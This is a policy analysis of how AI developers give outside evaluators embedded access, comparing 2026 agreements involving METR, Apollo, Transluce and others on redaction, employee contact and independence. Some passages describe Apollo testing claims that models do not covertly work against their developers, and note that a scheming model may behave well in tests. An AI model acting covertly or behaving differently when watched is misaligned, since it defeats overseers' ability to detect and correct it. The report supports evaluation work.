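The table compares the summer pilot with the three autumn agreements whose terms are clearest. It draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo's statement as Mowshowitz quotes it, and press reports of the others. The press reports include Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, which covers METR's funding. A dash marks a term missing from these accounts.

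| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November | Transluce at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Two, one from each organisation | Six | Six | — |
| Duration | Three weeks | — | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems opened | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI devices that stayed on site | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected public and unreleased models, training snapshots and data, test results, monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw written reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
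| Contact with employees | Some technical staff; OpenAI escorted the researchers | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Approval of evaluators' staff | — | — | — | OpenAI reviews and approves each person |
| Payment | — | METR accepts no payment for its work, but developers give it model access and usage credits | — | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
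| Redaction right | Sensitive information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Right to disclose redactions | No independent right | METR can question them publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
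| Disputes | — | Public objection to redactions | Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |

The table omits OpenAI's agreements with METR and Goodfire, for which Mother Jones found only vague or undefined descriptions of access. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, read transcripts and see the monitoring records. It chooses its own priorities and experiments within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

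Goodfire's agreement hardly belongs in the same category. OpenAI says Goodfire's analysis of models during training is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also noted The Information's report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but the public would learn more about OpenAI's safety from an evaluator who reports mainly to the public.

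Redaction rights are the best evidence for OpenAI's argument that terms improve with practice. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose what OpenAI had cut. They said they expected more transparency in future, and by November both Apollo and Transluce had won the right to tell readers how cuts affected their conclusions. A standard copied from the pilot would have been worse than what evaluators negotiated a few months later. But METR and Redwood also said they had been able to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations, so part of the improvement at OpenAI only restored what evaluators had obtained before.

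A right to complain about redactions doesn't give readers the missing evidence. In November, METR published an analysis, separate from the embedded team's work, of how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. Using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News reports that METR could not give readers its more detailed estimates because of the redactions.

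Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other companies how to speed up too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The second reason is serious but also convenient, because almost anything that helps a rival build better models also helps it build them faster. An agreement that limits redactions to narrow categories has to specify whether this counts as a safety reason or a commercial one, so that the developer can't choose whichever category fits.

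Under another clause, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The clause has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But a warning that nobody can document would reach the public only if OpenAI agreed to confirm it. Apollo's main protection is that it can report a refusal.

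Transluce can test at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models but can't publish any results about it. OpenAI's staff may be using such a model long before release, so this rule could keep the public from seeing findings about the system that matters most at that moment. The full report still goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the committee independent and can take disagreements to it directly.

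This is the most developed disputes procedure of the four, though its final step is still within OpenAI's own governance. It also has to work fast, because if a dispute over access took two weeks to reach the committee and get an answer, a third of the six-week pilot would be over.

### What "employee-like" access would mean

Many safety researchers said OpenAI's November terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thought conversations with employees mattered because they "help you find your blind spots". If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

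Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company dismissed him. He called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly, and argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access and aren't just hired for a specific job. Korbak was in dispute with the company by then, but Transluce, one of OpenAI's own assessors, agreed with him on the narrow question of access. It wrote that its access was not comparable to employee-level or "employee-like" access.

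OpenAI replied that it was giving assessors deep access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, the ones most important for testing key safety claims. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Boise State Public Radio's account of the reply includes no answer about Slack.

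Behind this quarrel are two different ideas of what an embedded evaluator is for. OpenAI's agreements start from safety claims. Apollo, for example, will test four of them:

- training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behavior;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

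An evaluator checking the four claims needs the evidence relevant to them, and OpenAI can reasonably ask why the evaluator should also see unrelated messages. METR's arrangement at Anthropic treats the evaluator, as a starting point, like a colleague on the risk assessment team, who may come across a problem that no claim covers. OpenAI's approach is easier to secure, and its results are easier to check. Anthropic's approach is more likely to find what the company overlooked or would prefer not to discuss.

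Altman's phrase describes the second idea, and on that reading OpenAI has not yet done what he promised. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion but welcomed the agreements because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Anthropic's version also has limits. METR's team doesn't routinely see the model architecture, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and weaker publication rights.

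### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information and breaking company policies. AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three were Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all posted publicly about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks.

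The three disputed this account in an open letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its advisory bodies. They denied mishandling information, dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs, or leaking details of new model designs to The Information. According to the letter, as reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, Korbak believed company policy allowed his contacts with outside evaluators. They wrote that he used these contacts to build trust during the Hugging Face investigation, when staff were still developing internal procedures. Balesni was working on monitorability, or whether people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to spot trouble. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

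In a separate account, Wang wrote that OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email inbox. According to Wang, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. She said she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

OpenAI answered on 9 October. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

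These statements don't give an outsider enough to decide who is right. According to the letter, former colleagues had become unsure what they were allowed to say to outside experts, which matters for embedded evaluation even if OpenAI had good reasons. Employees who are unsure will probably say less, whether or not their fear is justified, and an evaluator will find it hard to tell whether they have nothing to report or are being careful.

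A written rule would help both sides. It could list what employees may tell an embedded evaluator without asking first, what needs approval, and who gives that approval. It could also protect employees who follow it in good faith, as a safe harbor protects researchers. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to treat METR's team as colleagues, which is a step in this direction but weaker than a promise not to fire anyone over a conversation with an evaluator.

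### What the trials can teach

OpenAI's case for separate agreements depends on somebody learning from them. The November agreements aren't well designed for that, because they differ in many ways. If Apollo finds more problems than Transluce, the reason could be its longer stay, its different subject, or its access to different people and records. A better trial would keep most terms the same and vary one or two. For instance, two teams could work on the same task for the same number of weeks, with one free to talk to any employee and the other only to those on an approved list.

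Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides on every request for further access, and Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If every embedded evaluator reported this, readers could see which kinds of request developers usually refuse and which refusals most weaken evaluators' conclusions. OpenAI has also promised to share its lessons, but it would be reporting on restrictions it imposed itself. Someone would then have to gather the lessons from different companies, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, might do this.

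Some terms need no further trial. Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce all let the evaluator tell readers when redactions are a problem. Apollo's terms also forbid cutting a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Developers could adopt these terms as common minimums now and keep experimenting with depth of access, where the right terms are still uncertain.

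Transluce's staff were due to start at OpenAI in early December 2026. After the pilot, the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 based on "broader and deeper embedded access", but they have not finalised the details. If OpenAI really regards its current limits as a starting point, the second agreement should relax some of them.

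## The developers' association as coordinator

The Frontier Model Forum already brings rival AI companies together to work on safety, so it could collect what each of them learns from its contracts with evaluators. It could then write a template contract for developers and evaluators to adapt to each project. The main doubt is whether an association that developers fund and run should write the rules for examining them.

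### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023. That October it appointed its first director, Chris Meserole, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Reuters (2023) reported that backers and partners had committed more than $10 million to a research fund. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum later. BBB National Programs' biography of Meserole for a 2024 event, *Chris Meserole*, lists six members.

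The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page describes the Forum as a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the US tax category for business associations. Member companies pay fees and send representatives to the operating board that oversees the director. The Forum says it does not lobby. The page gives no figures for staff or budget. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum chose this broad definition to include companies slightly behind the leaders.

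The Forum concentrates on severe risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Research on bias, privacy or copyright would mostly fall outside its main work, so a contract written there might suit evaluators much better than academics who want access to study those topics.

Rival developers have worked together through the Frontier Model Forum to finance the fund, which The Decoder says supports independent researchers, and to publish joint papers, the first of which was on attacking models to find their weaknesses. The Forum lists information sharing as an initiative on its website. Companies need confidentiality rules to exchange safety information, as they do to give evaluators access. But neither the fund nor the papers require members to give anyone access to a model.

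### What the 2025 report asks of developers

The Forum's fullest treatment of outside testing is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published in August of that year. It gives three purposes for bringing in outsiders:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to a decision to release.
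- Robustness work uses the assessor's own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards.
- Supplementation adds expertise the developer lacks, for instance from biosecurity specialists who help design a test.

Researchers need different access for different purposes. Someone rerunning a test needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits developers often find hard to supply. For assessors using their own methods, a representative model and existing documents "may be sufficient", though a version with limited safety training might help. Testers who attack the model need the safeguards in place, a list of known weaknesses, and the company's rules on what the model may produce.

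Assessors have to show that they can handle privileged access securely before they receive it. They should follow strict rules on data, sign confidentiality agreements and control who sees the material. Developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights.

The Forum's phrase sounds similar to Bucknall and Trager's "minimal sufficient access", but they start from what the researcher needs. If the developer decides what is necessary, the Forum's wording sets an upper limit on access, which could fall below even Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level.

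The report leaves the important choices to each company. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what they consider useful. The Forum says it is describing current practice "rather than prescribed standards", and the report sets no minimum number of days, limits on redaction or procedure for disputes. It also allows a developer's own employees to carry out "open-ended" assessments if they are sufficiently independent. A protocol for outside access would have to rule this out.

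The Forum identified much of the missing work. It called for secure testing environments, computing resources, sustainable funding, rules on sharing findings, and guidelines on which kind of access suits each type of assessment. A template contract could cover most of these.

### The case for using the association

The Forum's greatest advantage is its membership. The six companies on the 2024 list include the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An evaluator would have to persuade each company to sign even excellent terms, whereas Forum members would be agreeing to terms they had helped write. Their engineers could also spot a clause that would be impossible to carry out.

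The Forum is also a plausible place to compare confidential contracts. Its staff or an outside lawyer could read each company's agreements and report only how their clauses differ. Members would not have to show one another their model designs or release plans. A public consultation could collect opinions about good terms, but companies would be less likely to reveal in public which security measures had failed.

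The members could also start without a new law, using a voluntary contract while governments decide what to require. After officials' attempt to create a joint public-private regulator stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

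### Turning separate agreements into a model contract

The redaction clause is a good place to begin, because several agreements already let evaluators tell readers about redactions. The Forum would first collect the wording in members' existing contracts. A common version might let any evaluator disclose that the developer removed material and explain the effect of the removal, without revealing what was removed.

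The drafters would then decide which parts every contract should share. The right to disclose a cut could be a fixed minimum. The list of confidential subjects could be a set of options, since a company testing biological risks has different secrets from one opening its training records. Names, dates and fees would stay blank for each company and evaluator to fill in. They would still sign separate contracts, but they would have much less to negotiate.

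Evaluators and academics should see the draft before members finalize it. The Forum invited comments on its 2025 report, but comments leave the final decision with the companies. Outsiders would have more influence with half the seats on the drafting committee, especially if the Forum had to publish their objections.

Next, the board would have to approve the text. Suppose four members accept the redaction clause and two refuse. If the Forum requires unanimity, the two can weaken the clause for everyone, and if a majority is enough, they may decline to use the contract. The Forum could instead publish the stronger text and have every member list the clauses it doesn't follow, with reasons, so that readers could see which companies had refused.

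Finally, the members would try the contract and revise it on a fixed date. If every evaluator using the contract reported each time it was refused access, as Transluce plans to, the Forum would rely less on its members' recollections when it revised the text.

### Members would set the terms of their own scrutiny

A developer benefits from cheap, quick assessments and from control over embarrassing findings. Six developers on a board would still share these interests. They might agree much more readily on strict security for evaluators than on a right to publish.

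In its launch announcement, *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to help guide its strategy. An older version of its *Our mission* page still promised a global advisory board, but the current version does not mention one. The Forum may not have dropped the idea, but the only governing body the page now describes consists of members' representatives.

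The Forum comes closest to a reply in its 2025 report, which lists independent judgement as one feature of a good assessment and says outside work complements a company's internal checks but doesn't replace them. But an evaluator with independent judgement can still have too little access to reach a conclusion. The Forum's reply would be stronger if people outside the member companies could veto changes to the access and publication clauses.

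A Forum contract would also bind only those who signed it. SpaceXAI and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, are not on the 2024 membership list, and neither are Mistral and Cohere. Non-members may still be willing to accept common terms. Mistral and Cohere joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which companies promised to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed. The Forum should therefore let non-members adopt its contract too.

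### What competition law allows

Evaluators supply a service to companies that compete with each other. If those companies jointly decide which evaluators to use or what to pay them, they may be restricting competition among evaluators. US courts judge many agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

A safety motive does not settle that question. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous engineering. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought the ruling may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Another warned of a long history of anticompetitive standards set "under color of safety justifications".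 But a third thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns within current law, and most of the experts opposed a special exemption.

The September 2026 argument over an antitrust exemption was mainly about slowing AI development, which is a harder case than access terms. Amodei had proposed a narrow waiver for safety coordination. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies feared it would strengthen the largest firms. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

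Some members think they can already work together on safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies need no waiver to do so, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Miller, a competition lawyer, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

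How much developers can coordinate under competition law depends on the subject. In 2014 the US agencies said in a statement that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking that law. Mondaq considers the statement a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports. It treats coordination on technical standards, deployment conditions and release timing as legally riskier, because these can affect what companies make and when they sell it. The table applies that distinction to an access contract. The placements are inferences from general principles, and an agency might disagree with them.

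| Subject | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing evaluators | Published requirements for skill and security that any evaluator can try to meet | A shared list of approved evaluators, or an agreement to turn one away |
| Payment | Each developer negotiates its own fee | A common fee or a cap on fees |
| Time | A minimum period of access to a fixed version, which may continue after release | A promise that no member will release a model until the period ends |
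| Confidential information | Evaluators keep each company's material separate | Members see one another's unreleased test results or launch plans |

The clause requiring 20 business days of testing before every release may be sensible for safety, but competitors who adopt it together are also agreeing to delay their releases. The drafters could reduce this problem by giving researchers access earlier in training, or by letting each developer decide whether to wait for the findings.

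The Forum could send its draft to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the department and the Federal Trade Commission are also revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. A letter or new guidelines would reduce uncertainty, but neither would prevent a private lawsuit. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The suit concerns the pace of development, not access, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about any joint commitment.

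### Enforcement and the planned Standards Authority

The Forum's mission page describes no penalties, inspections or complaints procedure. An evaluator with a signed contract could still sue a developer that broke it, but a small nonprofit may not want to sue a company whose cooperation it needs next year. The Forum could publish breaches or make compliance a condition of membership, but its board would have to vote for these powers and later use them against a company represented on the board.

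Three of the Forum's founders are planning a separate standards body. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Their model is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms under a federal agency's oversight and can fine or expel brokers. The new body would start without government oversight, and its founders have not set out its enforcement powers.

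The plan goes well beyond the Forum's current work. 李 lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and qualifications for auditors. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. Its possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, though the group has not yet approached everyone on its list. If she took the post while METR was evaluating the founders' models, someone else would have to decide whether METR qualified as an auditor.

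The founders may want a new body because the Forum's membership is too broad to agree on strong rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the regulator that the White House had considered, and the working group does not expect to include Meta in the Authority's first round of assessments. Leaving Meta out would make agreement easier, but the assessments would then not cover a major developer. Someone who had worked with the Forum raised the more basic concern that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another institution, which may not solve the problem.

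## Evaluators setting their own minimum terms

Evaluators sign the access contracts too, so they don't have to wait for developers to write a template or launch a Standards Authority. They can agree among themselves on the minimum terms they will accept. The AI Evaluator Forum has started to do this with a standard called AEF-1 and an open letter on embedded evaluation. But two months after its leaders signed that letter, some of them accepted terms that fell short of it.

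### The AI Evaluator Forum

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that work together on standards for oversight. The chair is Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance and a former acting director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The invitation to the launch in San Diego, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, described the members as working in the public interest, while NPR calls the forum an industry group. Speakers at the launch came from METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and several universities, among others.

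It has twelve member organisations, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). They include Guidelight, whose chief executive once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Bak-Coleman objects to where many members get their money. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. His map of these links, which he built with a lot of help from AI, doesn't show that any donor changed a finding. But it is relevant to his main question, which is whether the public would trust such an arrangement.

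### AEF-1 and the September letter

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is dated 4 December 2025. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR staff contributed to it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency.

Its independence conditions require that the developer has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2) and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest (section 2.4). The disclosure must cover any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

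Bak-Coleman's follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticizes the wording of the employment question. It covers only people who hold both jobs at the same time, so someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats the previous 48 months as relevant. In METR's November report on Anthropic, the answer was no even though one evaluator had been discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman's account of the job talks relies on METR's own disclosures, though, so METR told readers more than the question required. The general duty in section 2.4 arguably covers job offers already, but people filling in a checklist tend to answer the question as written, and the wording would be easy to fix.

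For embedded work, the Evaluator Forum set out its demands in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter published on 18 September. It asks for five things:

- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
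- **Several evaluators.** They should cover different risks, and be free to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board. Developers have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
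- **Protection from retaliation.** This covers lawsuits, and also funding, which should continue after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

More than 100 people had signed the letter by publication, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and the executive directors or chief executives of several evaluators. All signed in a personal capacity. The letter calls on companies to change their behavior, but it doesn't commit any evaluator to turning away companies that don't.

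The letter cites work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as examples of early adoption of AEF-1, but it cites no developer. The closest thing to acceptance by developers is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came with an AEF-1 checklist. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning, along with information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. So developers will cooperate with an evaluator that reports under AEF-1, at least when they can decide which non-public information it discloses.

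### How a shared floor would work

Suppose one evaluator insists on 20 days of access and the right to publish, while another will accept 10 days and let the developer approve the report. A developer that wants an easy assessment hires the second. The first evaluator, expecting this, may weaken its terms before anyone asks. If both refuse to accept less than 20 days and the right to publish, the developer can no longer get easier terms by choosing between them. It has to accept those terms, find another evaluator or go without a report.

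The developer's choice among these options depends on how much the report is worth to it. Suppose a credible report is worth 10 to the developer, and the burden of meeting the minimum terms, in staff time, delay and possible embarrassment, is 6. The developer gains 4. With a new testing firm that has laxer terms, the burden would be only 2. If readers trust the new firm's report just as much, the developer gains 8 by using that firm, and the only effect of the minimum terms is that the established evaluators lose the work. If readers' doubts about the new firm make its report worth only 3, the developer gains 1 from it and does better to accept the minimum terms. If nobody is pressing the developer for evidence, so that even a credible report is worth only 5, the burden of meeting the minimum terms exceeds the benefit.

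In late 2026, some of these conditions favored evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes companies turning to a handful of small groups for help. The companies also had reasons to want credible reports. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its four assessors. A developer being sued over its safety record gains little from a report that people assume it wrote.

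But minimum terms don't bind evaluators who never agreed to them. When Anthropic chose Accenture, its business partner, as its first embedded evaluator, Tom's Guide noted the conflict with the letter's condition on commercial ties. Anthropic later brought in METR too, so hiring Accenture didn't exclude the nonprofits, but it showed that a developer can use evaluators outside their group.

Commercial firms may also have ties to a developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says that if Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the assessment. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, minimum terms that allow competitors to own evaluators will be hard to maintain if the owners want different terms.

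Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which developers can withdraw. METR takes no fees from developers, but it relies on them for models and usage credits, which Scripps News reports it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* give an idea of what it could do without this support. METR did three of them with no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights for anyone to download. The listed evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were all partnerships. An evaluator that refused OpenAI's terms could still test the public product, but it would lose access to the unreleased models and internal records that make embedded work worth doing.

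Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back, and that AEF-1 has no way to deal with this pressure. A fund that doesn't depend on any one developer would at least ease the financial pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start. Evaluators could then afford to turn down a bad contract, although their income would still come from the developers as a group, and the fund couldn't replace lost access to a model.

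Refusing terms jointly also carries a legal risk, since evaluators compete with one another just as developers do. In 1986 the US Supreme Court upheld an order against Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, rejecting their argument that the refusal protected patients. Evaluators would face less legal risk if each decided separately whether to adopt a published standard. But that would weaken the minimum terms, because no evaluator could be sure that the others would refuse worse ones.

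### The 2026 agreements against the minimums

The table compares three of the autumn agreements with AEF-1's two conditions on independence and the letter's five. "Unclear" means the public accounts don't settle the point.

| Minimum | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1: no control by the developer | Met on payment, since METR takes none | Unclear | Unclear: no payment, but OpenAI approves each team member |
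| AEF-1: conflicts of interest disclosed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Letter: independence and editorial control | Met on the published terms | Partly met: OpenAI can't cut a finding merely for being unfavorable, but can cut the evidence for it | Missed: no results on internal-only models |
| Letter: several evaluators, free to report disagreements | Met on number; otherwise unclear | Met on number; otherwise unclear | Met on number; otherwise unclear |
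| Letter: narrow, time-limited redaction and contact with the board | Met on narrow categories; otherwise unclear | Missed on redaction, which covers confidential information generally; otherwise unclear | Missed on redaction; met on contact with a board committee |
| Letter: protection from retaliation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Letter: access like a senior risk assessor's | Nearly met: Anthropic withholds model architecture | Missed: selected material and approved employees | Missed, by Transluce's own account |

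METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that the six METR staff have company hardware and office space. Anthropic announced these terms four weeks after the letter, but it may well have offered similar terms without the Evaluator Forum. Anthropic's chief executive had called for embedded evaluators six days before the letter came out, and the letter opens by welcoming such calls.

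Redactions can still remove the evidence that matters most. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's cuts to the November analysis included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

The OpenAI agreements cast more doubt on whether evaluators would hold to minimum terms. Transluce's chief executive, its chief scientist and Stosz had all signed the letter demanding access like a senior employee's, but in November their organisation accepted much less. METR wrote in October, as Mother Jones reports, that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. A month later, it took on a narrower assessment at OpenAI than it had proposed.

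There are decent reasons for this. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR evaluates models partly to try out arrangements between evaluators and developers, which it can't do without taking part. Transluce's agreement is a six-week pilot, and Transluce said publicly that its access fell short. But for now, evaluators ask for the letter's conditions without insisting on them, and a developer that reads those conditions alongside the November agreements will learn that it can offer less.

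### Levels of assurance and safety claims

An evaluator that isn't in a position to refuse limited access could accept it and give the result a lower grade. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit whose executive director signed the September letter, has proposed a scale that would make this possible. AVERI says the public can't check many safety details because they are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It wants auditors with secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with agreed standards.

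Its four AI Assurance Levels indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. They range from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception. According to a summary by the security vendor RockCyber, the proposal would start all frontier AI at AAL-1 and have the leading developers move up to AAL-2 soon, but it describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet achievable. Charnock and colleagues proposed similarly named access levels, AL1 to AL3, but these describe the access an evaluator receives, and an evaluator with excellent access could still do a poor audit.

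In the example of the new testing firm, the established evaluators kept their bargaining power only if readers could tell a strong report from a weak one. A grade printed on the cover would help readers do that. The developer could still buy the cheaper assessment but couldn't present it as the more expensive kind. For this to work, the evaluators would have to grade their own reports strictly, including those from work they had accepted on poor terms.

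Evaluators looking for scheming have particular reason to work inside the developer's company, because a scheming model may behave well in tests, in which case they need records of its training and use. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), an evaluator takes a specific safety claim made by the developer, tries to verify or falsify it, and reports the result publicly. Apollo borrows much of this approach from auditing in other high-stakes industries and calls it a minimal starting point.

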